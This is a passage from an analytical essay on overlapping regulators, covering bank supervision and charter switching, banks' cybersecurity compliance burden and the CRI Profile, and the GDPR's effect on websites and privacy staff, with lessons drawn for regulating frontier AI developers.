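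Bank failures offer some evidence on whether federal or state supervisors rated banks more accurately. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% larger in states whose failure rate was one standard deviation higher. In states with larger gaps, banks had also repaid less of the government's crisis aid, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation larger was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank".

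These links are consistent with lenient examiners delaying repairs, but they do not establish it. A problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so the problem-bank result partly uses ratings to predict ratings. A weak local economy could also cause both leniency and failures. Agarwal and colleagues found that state leniency was most strongly associated with high unemployment, apparently because state supervisors worry about local jobs and lending. They acknowledge that a causal reading needs further assumptions, and that the ideal number of problem banks is not zero because some risk-taking is useful.

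Resources also mattered, as state examiners were closer to their federal counterparts where they had more experience. There is weaker evidence that spending on training helped. The study found no support for the idea that examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to work there, and examiners in the more lenient states were less likely to move into finance.

The banks in the rotation were mostly small, and all had earned a 1 or 2 at their previous examination. The non-member banks, which make up most of the sample, had average assets of only $95 million in 1996. A frontier developer is far more complicated to examine. The study found that state supervisors were more lenient with larger banks, but it could not establish whether this was because these banks are harder to understand, matter more to the local economy or pay higher fees.

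### When the bank chooses its supervisor

Overlapping rules can be cumulative, where a company must satisfy all of them, or alternative, where it picks which one to follow. Adding a lenient supervisor to a cumulative system may waste time, but companies still answer to the strict one. In an alternative system, companies can escape the strict supervisor by choosing the lenient one. The bank rotation falls between the two, because both supervisors have authority over the bank but only one examines it at a time.

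A bank can instead change its regulator by changing its charter. In November 2006, Countrywide Financial, then the biggest US mortgage lender, announced that it would give up its national bank charter and become a thrift. According to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), this would move $88.9 billion of assets to what some considered a more tolerant regulator. The company said it wanted one regulator instead of two, since the OCC supervised its bank and the Fed supervised the parent. OTS (2007) approved the change the following March and promised "unified regulation and oversight".

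The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later gave a different explanation for Countrywide's switch, which Agarwal and colleagues cite. The OCC had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and the Fed disliked its option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. Both explanations may be true, and an outsider can hardly tell them apart, because a company will make the same request whether it wants less duplication or less scrutiny. The switch probably explains little of Countrywide's later losses, because the mortgage market was already deteriorating by March 2007.

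Colonial Bank is a clearer example of a bank avoiding a bad rating. In 2008, while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, Colonial switched from a national to a state charter, and it failed the next year. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, tested whether such cases are typical. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got an upgrade at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched. Among state banks, the shares were a third for those that kept their charter and half for those that switched.

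These figures could be misleading because supervisors are supposed to reject weak applicants, which would leave only the healthier banks among the switchers. Rezende therefore looked at fees, which give banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their health. The OCC and the states charge different fees for banks of the same size, and their fee schedules have kinks and jumps, such as one in New York at $50 million of assets, so some banks could save money by switching whatever their condition.

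With this method, Rezende estimates that switching raises a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. That seems too high to take literally, but the simpler comparison shows an effect in the same direction. Banks benefit whether they move to or from a state charter, which suggests that supervisors favour newcomers and not merely that one charter is laxer. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating, so their ratings were probably too generous.

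Some banks switch for more innocent reasons. Most charter changes after the financial crisis were by small banks moving to state supervision. Law professor Arthur Wilmarth told the Richmond Fed that at a small bank, you were "more likely to get your phone call answered" by a state regulator than by the OCC. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS. It also restricted charter changes by troubled banks, as the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains.

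The state and EU laws on frontier AI are mostly cumulative, since a developer cannot escape California's law by following New York's. Developers therefore mostly cannot switch regulators as Countrywide did. The Riegle Act is a closer parallel to proposals that one authority accept another's audit or report in place of its own. Such an arrangement saves work, but it is only as rigorous as the weakest check it accepts.

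### Plans to merge or narrow bank supervision

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has long criticised the structure of US financial regulation. Its *Financial Regulation* (2016) describes a structure that splits responsibilities among agencies with overlapping authority, and that the Dodd-Frank Act left mostly in place. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary, the GAO found that this made regulation inefficient, led agencies to oversee similar institutions inconsistently, and gave consumers different levels of protection. The GAO also reported that regulators and others believed the structure had contributed to growth and stability. It asked Congress to consider changes, and in 2019 it suggested reducing the number of federal agencies that oversee the safety of banks.

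Merging agencies would reduce inefficiency more reliably than inconsistency. It would remove a duplicate examination almost by definition, but the merged agency could adopt the standards of either its stricter or its more lenient predecessor.

*Donald Trump Advisers Eye Bank Regulator Consolidation* (Heeb, Schwartz and Andriotis, 2025) reported in February 2025 that the president's advisers were discussing whether to fold the FDIC into the Treasury or combine its regulatory role with the OCC's. A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was "coordination via Treasury" and not consolidation, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Seeks More Control Over FDIC and OCC*. Karen Petrou, a financial policy analyst quoted in Semafor's *Treasury’s play for regulatory control puts it on collision course with Fed*, saw this as consolidation without a change in the law, with one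 part of government taking charge of the agencies' policies.

The agencies were still separate in October 2026, but they had begun to narrow their supervision. Bessent (2025) welcomed simpler FDIC examinations and a 30% cut in the OCC's fees for small banks. Rezende used fees to explain charter switching, so the cut may also attract banks to the OCC. In September 2026 the FDIC proposed giving state-chartered banks the exemption from some state laws that national banks have, for certain activities outside their home state (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*). That would reduce overlap and give banks less reason to switch charters. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, described a Fed plan to organise supervision into five regions and to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply.

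*Fixing the Fracture*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), argues for cutting duplication in bank supervision. In it, Amit Seru, one of the economists behind the rotation study, points out that the OCC and the FDIC separately examine the same national banks, and blames divided oversight for slow responses to Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, and Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. But Seru acknowledges that regulators may simply have failed to enforce their standards at Silicon Valley Bank, a problem that merging the agencies would not fix.

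Washington Mutual can also support the opposite conclusion, that the bank needed a second supervisor with more authority. CSBS objects that the OTS alone supervised the bank for most of its life, and that the FDIC had only limited backup powers. Other critics worry about supervisors' capacity. Ryan (2026) warns in *The oversight gap* that with fewer staff at the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC, banks will have to strengthen their own checks. Berry (2026) reports in *FDIC's Hill defends supervision and merger reforms* that the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, maintains that the changes are meant to make banks safer and not to dilute oversight.

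The 1994 reform affected state-chartered banks but not national banks, so economists could measure its effects. Most of the recent changes affect many kinds of bank at once and combine less duplication with lighter examination, so it will be harder to tell which of the two caused any later rise or fall in bank failures. The best comparison may be between banks just above the higher size thresholds, which face the tougher standards, and banks just below them.

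## Bank cybersecurity teams and their overlapping rules

Cybersecurity staff at American banks are probably the closest precedent for safety researchers at AI developers. Both are scarce specialists who deal with one kind of danger that several authorities regulate. Banks have complained for a decade that these rules take staff away from security work, and they have quantified the loss. They have also had a common set of security controls since 2018, long enough for it to have made a difference.

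### Many rules and several deadlines

The OCC, the Fed and the FDIC examine a bank's security as part of ordinary supervision, but many other authorities are also involved. In *Regulatory Divergence*, Feeney (2018) counted nine federal regulators of the financial sector and three self-regulatory organisations, plus the banking, insurance and securities agencies of every state. Christopher Feeney was then president of BITS, the technology division of the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which lobbies for large banks.

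GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) found 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements, from 37 agencies. Companies have to report incidents under 48 of them, and 15 of those apply to finance. No bank faces all 15, since some cover only credit unions or derivatives markets. GAO calls the regulations "potentially" duplicative because it counted rules that require the same type of report and did not establish how often one company has to file the same information twice.

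Suppose intruders lock a large bank's payment systems and copy its customer records. The table shows whom the bank may have to notify and the deadlines that authorities adopted or proposed.

| Recipient | Deadline | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's main federal regulator | 36 hours | The bank determines that the incident is serious enough to notify |
| New York's financial regulator, if the bank holds a New York licence | 72 hours | The bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred |
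| Investors, through a filing with the SEC | Four business days | The bank decides that the incident is material |
| CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, under a rule still pending in July 2026 | 72 hours | The bank reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred |
| EU financial authorities, if the bank operates there | Four hours for a first notice | The bank classifies the incident as major |

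A bank, like an AI developer, can cope with different deadlines by preparing for the shortest one. The conflict between confidential and public reporting is harder to manage. Pat Warren, a BPI vice president, told a House subcommittee that the SEC's rule can force a company to disclose an attack that is still going on, and that extortionists have used the rule as an extra threat against their victims (Warren, 2024, *Enhancing Cybersecurity by Eliminating Inconsistent Regulations*). If so, conflicting rules can increase risk directly, even if they take up no staff time.

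### Where the 40% and 70% figures come from

The best-known figure for the time security staff spend on compliance is one company's estimate. FSSCC's *Enhanced Cyber Risk Management Standards* (2017) is a letter to bank regulators from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government on security. It cited a 2016 internal survey of members, in which one multinational firm estimated that it devoted 40% of its cybersecurity effort to reconciling rules and demonstrating compliance.

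Feeney repeated the figure to the Senate in June 2017, crediting it to the security chief of one of BITS's largest member firms (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Cybersecurity Regulation Harmonization*, 2018). In 2018 Feeney again attributed it to one firm, adding that its experience "was not unique". That October, GFMA (2018), a global association of financial trade groups, announced that security chiefs in a survey reported spending nearly 40% of "their time" on compliance and reconciling examinations. An estimate by one firm for its whole team was now presented as a survey finding about the chiefs of many firms. Other respondents may have given similar answers, but neither Feeney's 2018 testimony nor GFMA's announcement gives the number of respondents or the survey question.

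The higher figure comes from Warren's testimony in July 2024, which cited a recent survey of large financial institutions. "Several firms" reported that their cybersecurity teams spent more than 70% of their time on regulatory compliance, while security chiefs at the same firms spent 30% to 50%. Warren did not disclose how many firms answered, how many reported the 70% figure, or how the survey defined compliance. If those firms had the highest figures, the average across all respondents could be much lower. MeriTalk, a trade publication, nevertheless reported that cyber teams "in the finance sector" spend more than 70% of their time on compliance.

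A separate Bank Policy Institute (BPI) survey covers all bank regulation, not just security rules. In a letter to the Fed, BPI reported that management at its average member bank spent 42% of its time on compliance in 2023, and boards spent 44%.

All of these numbers come from organisations that were asking the government to simplify the rules, and their members knew what the numbers were for, so there is reason to doubt their precision, though not to dismiss them. Warren plausibly explains that different regulators ask about the same systems, so the same technical people have to answer, and that a single examination can require hundreds or even thousands of pages. A bank can hire someone to assemble the files, but that person will still need to ask the engineers how the systems work.

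Some compliance work also makes banks safer, such as fixing a weakness that an examiner found. Even much of the pure paperwork would remain under a single regulator. Firms in Warren's survey said that 25% of the requests they received during examinations duplicated or resembled others. If that share held for all compliance work, and every request took equal effort, a team that spends 70% of its time on compliance could save 17.5% of its total time by eliminating those requests. If the team spent the saved time on security, security's share would rise from 30% to 47.5%, but compliance would still take more than half of the team's time. The calculation is crude, and near-duplicates may be unusually irritating to answer, but it suggests that the 70% figure mostly reflects how intensively the government supervises banks, and only partly how many supervisors there are.

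For that reason, the bank figures do not apply directly to AI developers. Large banks have resident examiners who can ask for documents at any time, whereas the frontier AI laws rely mainly on published frameworks and reports. Illinois's annual audits will be closer to a bank examination.

### What the government heard when it asked

In August 2023 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) asked the public about overlapping security rules. It received 86 responses from 11 of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and from trade associations and research groups. The first finding in ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) is that the lack of harmonisation harms security as well as raising costs. Many respondents said that spending on compliance drew resources away from their security programmes.

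ONCD states that the summaries do not represent its views, though people sometimes cite this conclusion as the White House's own. The consultation was also a poor way to measure the harm, because it asked for experiences of overlap, and the companies and associations with the most to complain about had the most reason to reply. The summary repeats FSSCC's statement that many security chiefs spend 30% to "upwards of 50 percent" of their time on compliance. That is close to the range Warren gave a month later and may rest on the same answers, so the two figures may not be independent.

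In its response, the Aerospace Industries Association said that it did not want to reduce security measures, only to simplify them and avoid multiple audits. Chang, Fatima and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Organizations’ Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science*, found that most respondents preferred rules made for their own sector to a single set for everyone. So the respondents who objected to fragmentation mostly wanted the regulators within each sector to agree with each other.

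ONCD distinguishes harmonisation from reciprocity. Under harmonisation, regulators use the same requirement, such as the same acceptable forms of multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password). Under reciprocity, one regulator also accepts another's finding that a company meets the requirement. Reciprocity saves more work, but the outcome then depends on which regulator checks. That matters if security regulators differ as much as bank examiners do. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones at the same banks.

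Progress since then has been slow. ONCD planned to test reciprocity in one part of a critical sector, and a bill in Congress would apply it more widely. But according to CyberScoop, the government paused some of its harmonisation work after an executive order in March 2025, pending a study that was still unfinished in mid-2026. A new national strategy in March 2026 made harmonisation a priority again, with implementation plans to follow.

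GAO has also asked companies about their experience. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026), another GAO report of the same title, describes a September 2025 panel of seven members, each from a different sector. Several said that duplicate requirements left them less time to respond to incidents or strengthen their systems. One asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?" Small organisations seemed to struggle most because they face many of the same rules without dedicated compliance staff. Seven people cannot show how common the problem is, but their views include experience from outside banking.

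### How the banks built a common set of statements

In 2015, banks asked regulators to align their rules with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which was already widely used. A joint working group followed in 2016, but the government side could not meet regularly, so the industry continued the work alone. The result is now called the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) Profile, after the non-profit that maintains it.

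According to Feeney, the industry began by mapping regulators' documents to the NIST framework and to ISO standards. More than 80% of the mappings covered the same topic in different words. The industry kept NIST's five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and added governance and supplier management, which regulators had been emphasizing more. It then wrote "diagnostic statements" under these headings, each combining several regulators' overlapping expectations into one sentence that a bank can assess itself against.

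CEMLA's *International frameworks for cyber resilience in the financial sector* (2019), a set of slides on the first version, reports that 150 institutions and 300 experts helped develop it. They reduced more than 2,300 regulatory provisions to 277 statements. Nine further questions sort institutions by how much damage their failure would do. Those in the highest group answer all 277 statements, and the others answer 262, 188 or 136.

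For example, statement ID.RA-5.2 is that the institution takes account of threat intelligence (information about likely attackers and their methods) from its participants, its suppliers and others in the industry. The bank chooses among eight answers, including "Partial", "Not Tested" and "I Don't Know". A list beside the statement identifies the rules it draws on, including three sections of New York's cybersecurity regulation, examination material from the federal derivatives regulator, several handbooks from the council of federal bank regulators, and international guidance for payment systems.

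The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Section 500.9*, one of the three New York sections, requires a company to assess the risks to its information systems periodically, and to update the assessment at least once a year and whenever a change in its business or technology materially affects the risk. Considering threat intelligence is a sensible part of such an assessment. But a bank could truthfully answer "Yes" to ID.RA-5.2 and still have missed the annual update, so it needs other statements, and the underlying rule, to establish that it complies.

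The Profile has grown since 2018. The current version has 318 statements, which consolidate over 2,500 requirements according to Cyber Compliance Watch's *CRI Cyber Risk Institute Profile for Financial Sector v2.1*. Elevate Consult's *CRI Profile Assessment and Implementation* gives 3,500 requirements, but also describes the reduction from requirements to statements as eight to one, which fits the lower number. Version 2.0 added general technology management and business continuity, among other subjects. The smallest institutions had the largest relative increase, about half, from 136 statements to 208. A common control set also makes it convenient to add requirements for everyone.

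In August 2026 the Treasury published voluntary security goals for banks' suppliers, many of which no financial regulator supervises. U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services* (2026) selects 113 controls from the Profile for suppliers of basic services and 167 for those that handle sensitive data or critical operations, compared with 208 for the smallest banks. If banks write these controls into their contracts, practices that began as regulatory duties will spread to companies the regulations don't cover, and a common minimum standard would form. So far, though, the goals are only a document, and the Treasury warns that following them does not guarantee compliance with any law.

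### Which regulators accept it

US regulators have welcomed the Profile without fully committing to it. According to the CEMLA slides, the Fed said that it would welcome information organised according to the Profile. The OCC went further, saying that it would base its assessments on the Profile if the industry moved to it. Accounts of the guidance from New York's regulator differ. Orrick (2021), a law firm, reports that the regulator requires no particular framework and mentions the Profile among those that companies commonly use for risk assessment. The ABA Banking Journal, published by a bankers' association that helped to create the Profile, reported that the regulator said the Profile "met" two sections of the regulation. A bank would be safer relying on the law firm's reading.

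The Profile became more important in August 2025, when federal bank regulators withdrew their own assessment tool. According to Elevate Consult, which sells assessments against the Profile, regulators now recommend it as one of two frameworks to use instead.

Examiners can still ask for whatever they like after accepting a framework. The CEMLA slides give the example of a requirement that a bank vet and monitor its suppliers. Under this requirement, the OCC asked for a description of outsourced software development, the Fed asked for documents on the whole life cycle of a supplier relationship, and two self-regulatory bodies asked three more questions between them. The bank had to give five different answers. Its vetting procedure met the same requirement each time, but none of its documents alone would have satisfied all the examiners.

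This seems to have remained a problem. In the survey Warren cited in 2024, six years after the Profile's launch, firms could reuse only 30% of their examination documents because the scope and timing of examinations differed slightly. In a podcast summarised in FS-ISAC's *The CRI Profile*, Josh Magri of the Cyber Risk Institute said that complete harmonisation is probably impossible and that regulators should aim for a common approach. Frontier developers will probably face a similar problem if each authority keeps asking its own questions.

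### One report for several authorities

Incident reporting should be easier to unify than examinations, because the facts of a breach are the same whoever receives them. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, published FIRE, a common format for incident reports. FIRE standardises the information a bank supplies, but each authority chooses whether to use it and can keep its own deadline and definition of a reportable incident.

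The European Commission proposed a more ambitious system in November 2025. A company would submit its report through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass it to the authorities responsible under the EU's laws on data protection, cybersecurity, financial firms' digital resilience and critical services. The energy company in BusinessEurope's example could then report a break-in once, but it would still have to work out which laws applied, because the proposal combines the filing more than the duties.

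In the United States, CISA's pending rule could add another report or replace some existing ones. GAO notes that CISA intends to explore letting financial companies satisfy two sets of reporting rules with one report where the contents are substantially similar. ONCD's *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) did not help settle this because it explicitly left incident reporting to a separate government council.

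### Did the saved time go into defence?

The industry promised that the Profile would give security staff more time to defend against attacks. The CEMLA slides list this time "at the keyboard" as a benefit for banks but give no measurement of it. GFMA promised that a community bank would face up to 73% fewer questions than with another common assessment tool. Manatt's *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0* reported this as a 49% to 73% reduction in compliance workload, depending on the bank's size. Fewer questions do not necessarily mean less work, because one broad question can take longer to answer than three narrow ones, and the count excludes the evidence that examiners request afterwards.

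The industry's estimates of the share of time spent on compliance rose from 40% before the Profile existed to more than 70% in 2024, when banks had been able to use it for almost six years. The two estimates come from different firms and possibly different questions, so they do not show that compliance work grew. New rules could also have used up whatever time the Profile saved. But anyone who claims that the Profile freed a large amount of time has to explain why the estimates went up.

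There is better evidence, though only anecdotal, that compliance displaced security work in the first place. Feeney described a firm that installed an attack-detection tool three to six months late because it was reconciling its practices with a new regulatory framework. This is crowding out in the strict sense, since the firm lacked a specific defence during the delay. Warren reported that several banks had paused or slowed new projects, including preparations for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they had resolved examiners' findings. Those delays could have either helped or harmed security, because an examiner who makes a bank repair a known weakness before it prepares for quantum computers may well have the priorities right.

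In Warren's account, other firms kept their projects on schedule, but their staff worked exceptionally long hours during examinations, and many teams suffered burnout and resignations. This is consistent with the multitask model, in which total effort rises with the pressure to document. A company could therefore show no loss of security work in the year of an examination but lose experienced staff the year after.

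Neither Feeney nor Warren compares breaches at banks that spend more time on compliance with breaches at banks that spend less, or breaches at the same bank before and after it adopted the Profile. Both acknowledge that regulation has made banks more secure, which is somewhat more credible because they were lobbying for relief. Total compliance time is therefore a poor measure of what banks lose, since some of that time improves security. Banks probably have the records needed for a proper test, since they know when they adopted the Profile, how many hours they charged to examinations, and how quickly they fixed serious vulnerabilities before and after.

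## How European privacy law changed company practice abroad

American banks answer to several authorities. With privacy law, by contrast, companies changed how they treated people whom the law did not protect. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. Researchers have since measured what websites did inside and outside its reach, and others have interviewed the staff who put privacy law into practice.

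### Five conditions for exporting a rule

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that markets alone can spread EU rules around the world, without treaties or other governments' cooperation. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the argument, sets out five conditions for EU rules to spread this way.

The regulator needs a market large enough that foreign companies would rather adapt than leave. The EU had about 500 million consumers when Bradford wrote, and a global web company could hardly replace them elsewhere. American carmakers, by contrast, sold almost no cars in Europe, so the EU's rules on recycling vehicles had little effect on them.

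It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with expertise and the power to punish violations. The GDPR greatly increased that power. According to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), the maximum fine for a privacy violation used to range from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. It is now €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

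To change company practice abroad, rules must be strict, because a company that meets the strictest standard can often ignore the others. The GDPR requires a legal basis, such as the user's consent, for any processing of personal data, and limits collection to the data needed for a stated purpose. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so European rules were stricter on most points.

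The targets of the rules must be inelastic, meaning they cannot move away. The EU's earlier privacy directive covered a foreign company only if it used equipment in the EU, so the company could escape the law fairly easily by moving its servers to another country. The GDPR covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Its reach therefore depends on the EU's 500 million consumers, who will not move away.

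The last condition is indivisibility. A company's conduct is indivisible if it cannot, or would rather not, behave differently in different markets.

### One practice or several

The other four conditions make foreign companies comply in Europe, but only indivisibility gives them a reason to follow the European rules elsewhere. Bradford distinguishes three forms. The legal form applies to mergers, since two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. The technical form applied to Google, which had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe and so adjusted its operations worldwide. The economic form is the most common in manufacturing, where a second production line may cost more than it earns.

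All three come down to one comparison. Let S be the yearly cost of maintaining a separate practice for the rest of the world, and L the extra profit from following looser rules there. The company will run a single practice if

S > L.

When separation is illegal or technically impossible, S is in effect infinite. The comparison can differ between duties in the same law. A tool that lets users download their data costs little to offer everywhere once it exists, and a company gains little by withholding it from Brazilians. For restrictions on targeted advertising, however, L may be a large part of the company's revenue. S can also fall over time, and Bradford points out that indivisibility gives companies a reason to invent ways of dividing their products.

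Bradford also considers the case where one country is stricter on one part of a rule and another country is stricter on a different part. A company that cannot separate its markets may then follow the strictest version of each part, and so meet a higher standard than any single regulator required. A frontier developer that wrote one incident-reporting procedure for all its regulators would be in this position.

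In 2018, Microsoft and Facebook took different approaches to privacy rights for users outside Europe. Microsoft announced that it would extend the main rights in the GDPR, including the rights to see, correct and delete one's data, to its consumers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms of service to move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent. The GDPR covers a company established in the EU even when its users live elsewhere, so while the Irish subsidiary was responsible for these users, they had European rights, and mistreating them could have led to European fines.

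Facebook said that it would apply the same privacy protections everywhere, and both it and Microsoft were willing to offer the same settings worldwide. But Facebook was unwilling to accept the same legal liability everywhere, and it only had to change a contract to avoid doing so. The companies' business models probably also played a part, as Facebook earned nearly all its money from advertising, while Microsoft earned most of its money from software and services. Some AI developers have also treated Europe separately by delaying releases there, and have attributed the delays to privacy law.

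Microsoft's promise was voluntary, but it had some legal force in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against a company that breaks its own published privacy policy. California's AI law treats a developer's safety framework in much the same way.

### What websites did with trackers

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, which gives a broader view of the web than two companies' announcements. They took 21 snapshots before the GDPR took effect and 12 after. When someone opens a web page, the browser usually also contacts other companies' servers for advertising, visitor statistics or videos. The average site in the sample contacted 15.6 of these outside domains. Any of them could collect personal data, and 6.7 of them answered with a cookie, a small file that lets the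 company recognise the same browser later.

The researchers sorted the sites by where the owner was based and where the audience was. They judged the audience by the site's country domain, its language and whether it ranked among the popular sites in any EU country. For each group, they estimated

log(D + 1) = site's average + trend + δ × after + noise,

where D is the number of outside domains a site contacts and "after" is 1 from 25 May 2018 onwards. The trend can have a different slope before and after that date, so δ captures only the sudden change. A δ of −0.022, for instance, is a drop of about 2.2%.

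| Website | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU owner, EU audience | Yes | Down 7.6% | Down 10.4% |
| EU owner, audience elsewhere | Yes | Down 4.9% | Down 6.5% |
| Owner elsewhere, EU audience | Yes, for visitors in the EU | Down 4.5% | Down 7.0% |
| Owner and audience elsewhere | No | Down 2.2% | Down 3.1% |

The sites in the last row, which make up 62% of the sample, had no legal duty to change anything. Peukert and colleagues regard their response as the first large-scale evidence of the Brussels effect in privacy law. It was small, at about a third of one outside domain per site, and it did not last. By November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level by October, whereas it stayed lower in the three groups that the law covered. (Cookies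 then declined again in all four groups, around the time that new versions of Safari and Firefox began to block them.)

The last row is also an odd test of Bradford's theory. Indivisibility concerns companies that serve both markets and would rather not run two versions, but these sites seemed to have no European audience. Peukert and colleagues suggest that some may have expected similar laws at home or planned to enter the EU later. Some may have been unsure whether the law applied to them, because regulators had not yet settled when a foreign site counts as targeting Europeans.

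I think the third row is a better test. The GDPR covered those sites only when they dealt with people in the EU, so they could have kept all their trackers for Americans. The main data came from a crawler in California, so the 4.5% drop is what an American visitor would have experienced. A second dataset, collected through a browser plugin, also showed declines for users in both the United States and the EU. Many sites with a mixed audience apparently did apply the same practice to all their visitors.

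Peukert and colleagues are careful about causation because a law with such a wide reach leaves no obvious control group, but they ruled out several other explanations. Piracy sites, which ignore the law, showed no significant change in May 2018. Websites in general also didn't change when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before it applied. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, broke in March 2018 and could have made websites wary of trackers. But requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal.

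Most of the change came from less popular sites. Among the world's 1,000 most visited sites, those with a foreign owner and an EU audience cut outside domains by only about 1%. The study cannot show whether the large sites had less to fix or were better able to defend their practices. Either way, the average response is a poor predictor of what a few very large AI developers will do.

The law also helped Google, the biggest tracking company, relative to its rivals. Google lost about 2.4% of its connections to websites, but its market share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Its share rose by 1.4 points from 39.4% in visitor statistics and by 0.4 points from 27.1% in advertising. Overall market concentration rose by 1.7% on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but it did not rise when Google was excluded. Johnson and colleagues, whom Peukert and colleagues cite, found a much larger increase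 of 17% in a sample of each country's top sites, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Google probably gained partly because a website can be jointly liable for what its tracking companies do with personal data. A site that cannot check its suppliers may prefer a large one with the resources to handle legal challenges. Google could also ask users once for consent that covered many of its services. If AI laws make companies responsible for the models they build on, those companies may similarly favour the developers with the biggest compliance departments.

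The drop in trackers was a change in practice, not just in documents, and it was greater for tracking companies that had disclosed collecting personal data. It is harder to say whether people became better off. Decarolis and Firullo, in a paper on the GDPR's economic impact, conclude that stronger rights made data use more transparent but only partly improved users' welfare, in part because people tire of consent requests. They also find that national authorities interpret the regulation differently, so companies faced different rules under the same text. On crowding out, Peukert and colleagues cite research by Bessen and others in which AI start-ups diverted limited resources to dealing with the GDPR. This hurt innovation, but it does not show that the start-ups did less to protect privacy.

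### Did privacy staff gain influence or produce paper?

Law can also work by changing who has influence inside a company. A 1994 study of seven American companies found that they neglected privacy because the law was ambiguous and enforcement lax. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2011) interviewed chief privacy officers regarded by their peers as leaders in the field. American privacy law was still widely criticised as weak and confusing, and Bamberger and Mulligan thought the criticism largely accurate. Yet the officers described their work as more than following procedures for notice and consent. They treated the legal rules as a minimum and tried to prevent uses of data that would violate customers' expectations.

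Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change to the FTC's emergence as a privacy regulator, pressure from advocates, the media and the market, and the growth of a privacy profession. Ambiguity, a cause of neglect according to the 1994 study, now seemed to help. A company can easily ignore a vague duty if no regulator is active. With an active regulator, the company cannot simply tick off a list. It needs someone who can judge what the regulator and the public will accept, and that person gains influence.

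Bamberger and Mulligan's later study, *Privacy in Europe* (2013), points in a similar direction. It used interviews and questionnaires to compare Germany, Spain and France, which then all applied the same EU directive through their own laws and authorities. German companies treated data protection as part of a broader ethical framework. Spanish companies saw it as a matter of compliance, and their privacy staff tended to be rule-bound and isolated from the rest of the business. The study's tentative conclusions suggest that how a regulator behaves matters at least as much as the text of the law.

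Waldman (2020) was much gloomier, finding in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that policies, checklists and paper trails had replaced privacy protection in many companies. Waldman, a law professor, interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers over twenty months, attended industry conferences and webinars, and studied firms that sell compliance software. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Lawyers described risk programmes that were meant to address risks to customers but came to focus on the company's own risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

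Waldman draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating policies, training and complaint procedures, and that courts gradually accepted these as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. Waldman sees the same process beginning in privacy law. For example, the FTC often orders a company that has violated users' privacy to obtain regular outside assessments, but some assessors rely on assertions instead of examining the evidence independently, as they would in a true audit.

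This danger differs from crowding out. In Waldman's account, a company might have plenty of time for substantive work and still not do it, because the documents satisfy regulators and judges. Hiring more compliance staff could relieve crowding out but make this problem worse.

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the researchers spoke to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan started with recognised leaders, who were likely to work at companies that took privacy seriously and had reason to overstate their own influence. They told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that their project later included regulators as well as engineers at the same firms. Waldman studied lower-ranking employees and the compliance industry, where checklists are probably more common. Earlier interviewees referred some of Waldman's later ones, which can produce a sample of like-minded people, but Waldman also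 recruited more randomly at engineering conferences and through mailing lists.

Waldman (2017), in *Designing Without Privacy*, suggests a way to reconcile them. Privacy officers may set policy at the top but cannot build it into products by themselves. Engineers often made privacy decisions case by case and prioritised speed and efficiency. Gulati-Gilbert and Weitzner, in *Privacy Law in Practice*, read the earlier fieldwork in much the same way. They describe a growing community of knowledgeable privacy professionals who are limited by how their companies are organised. A safety lead at an AI developer could likewise get the published framework they want but be overruled on the release date.

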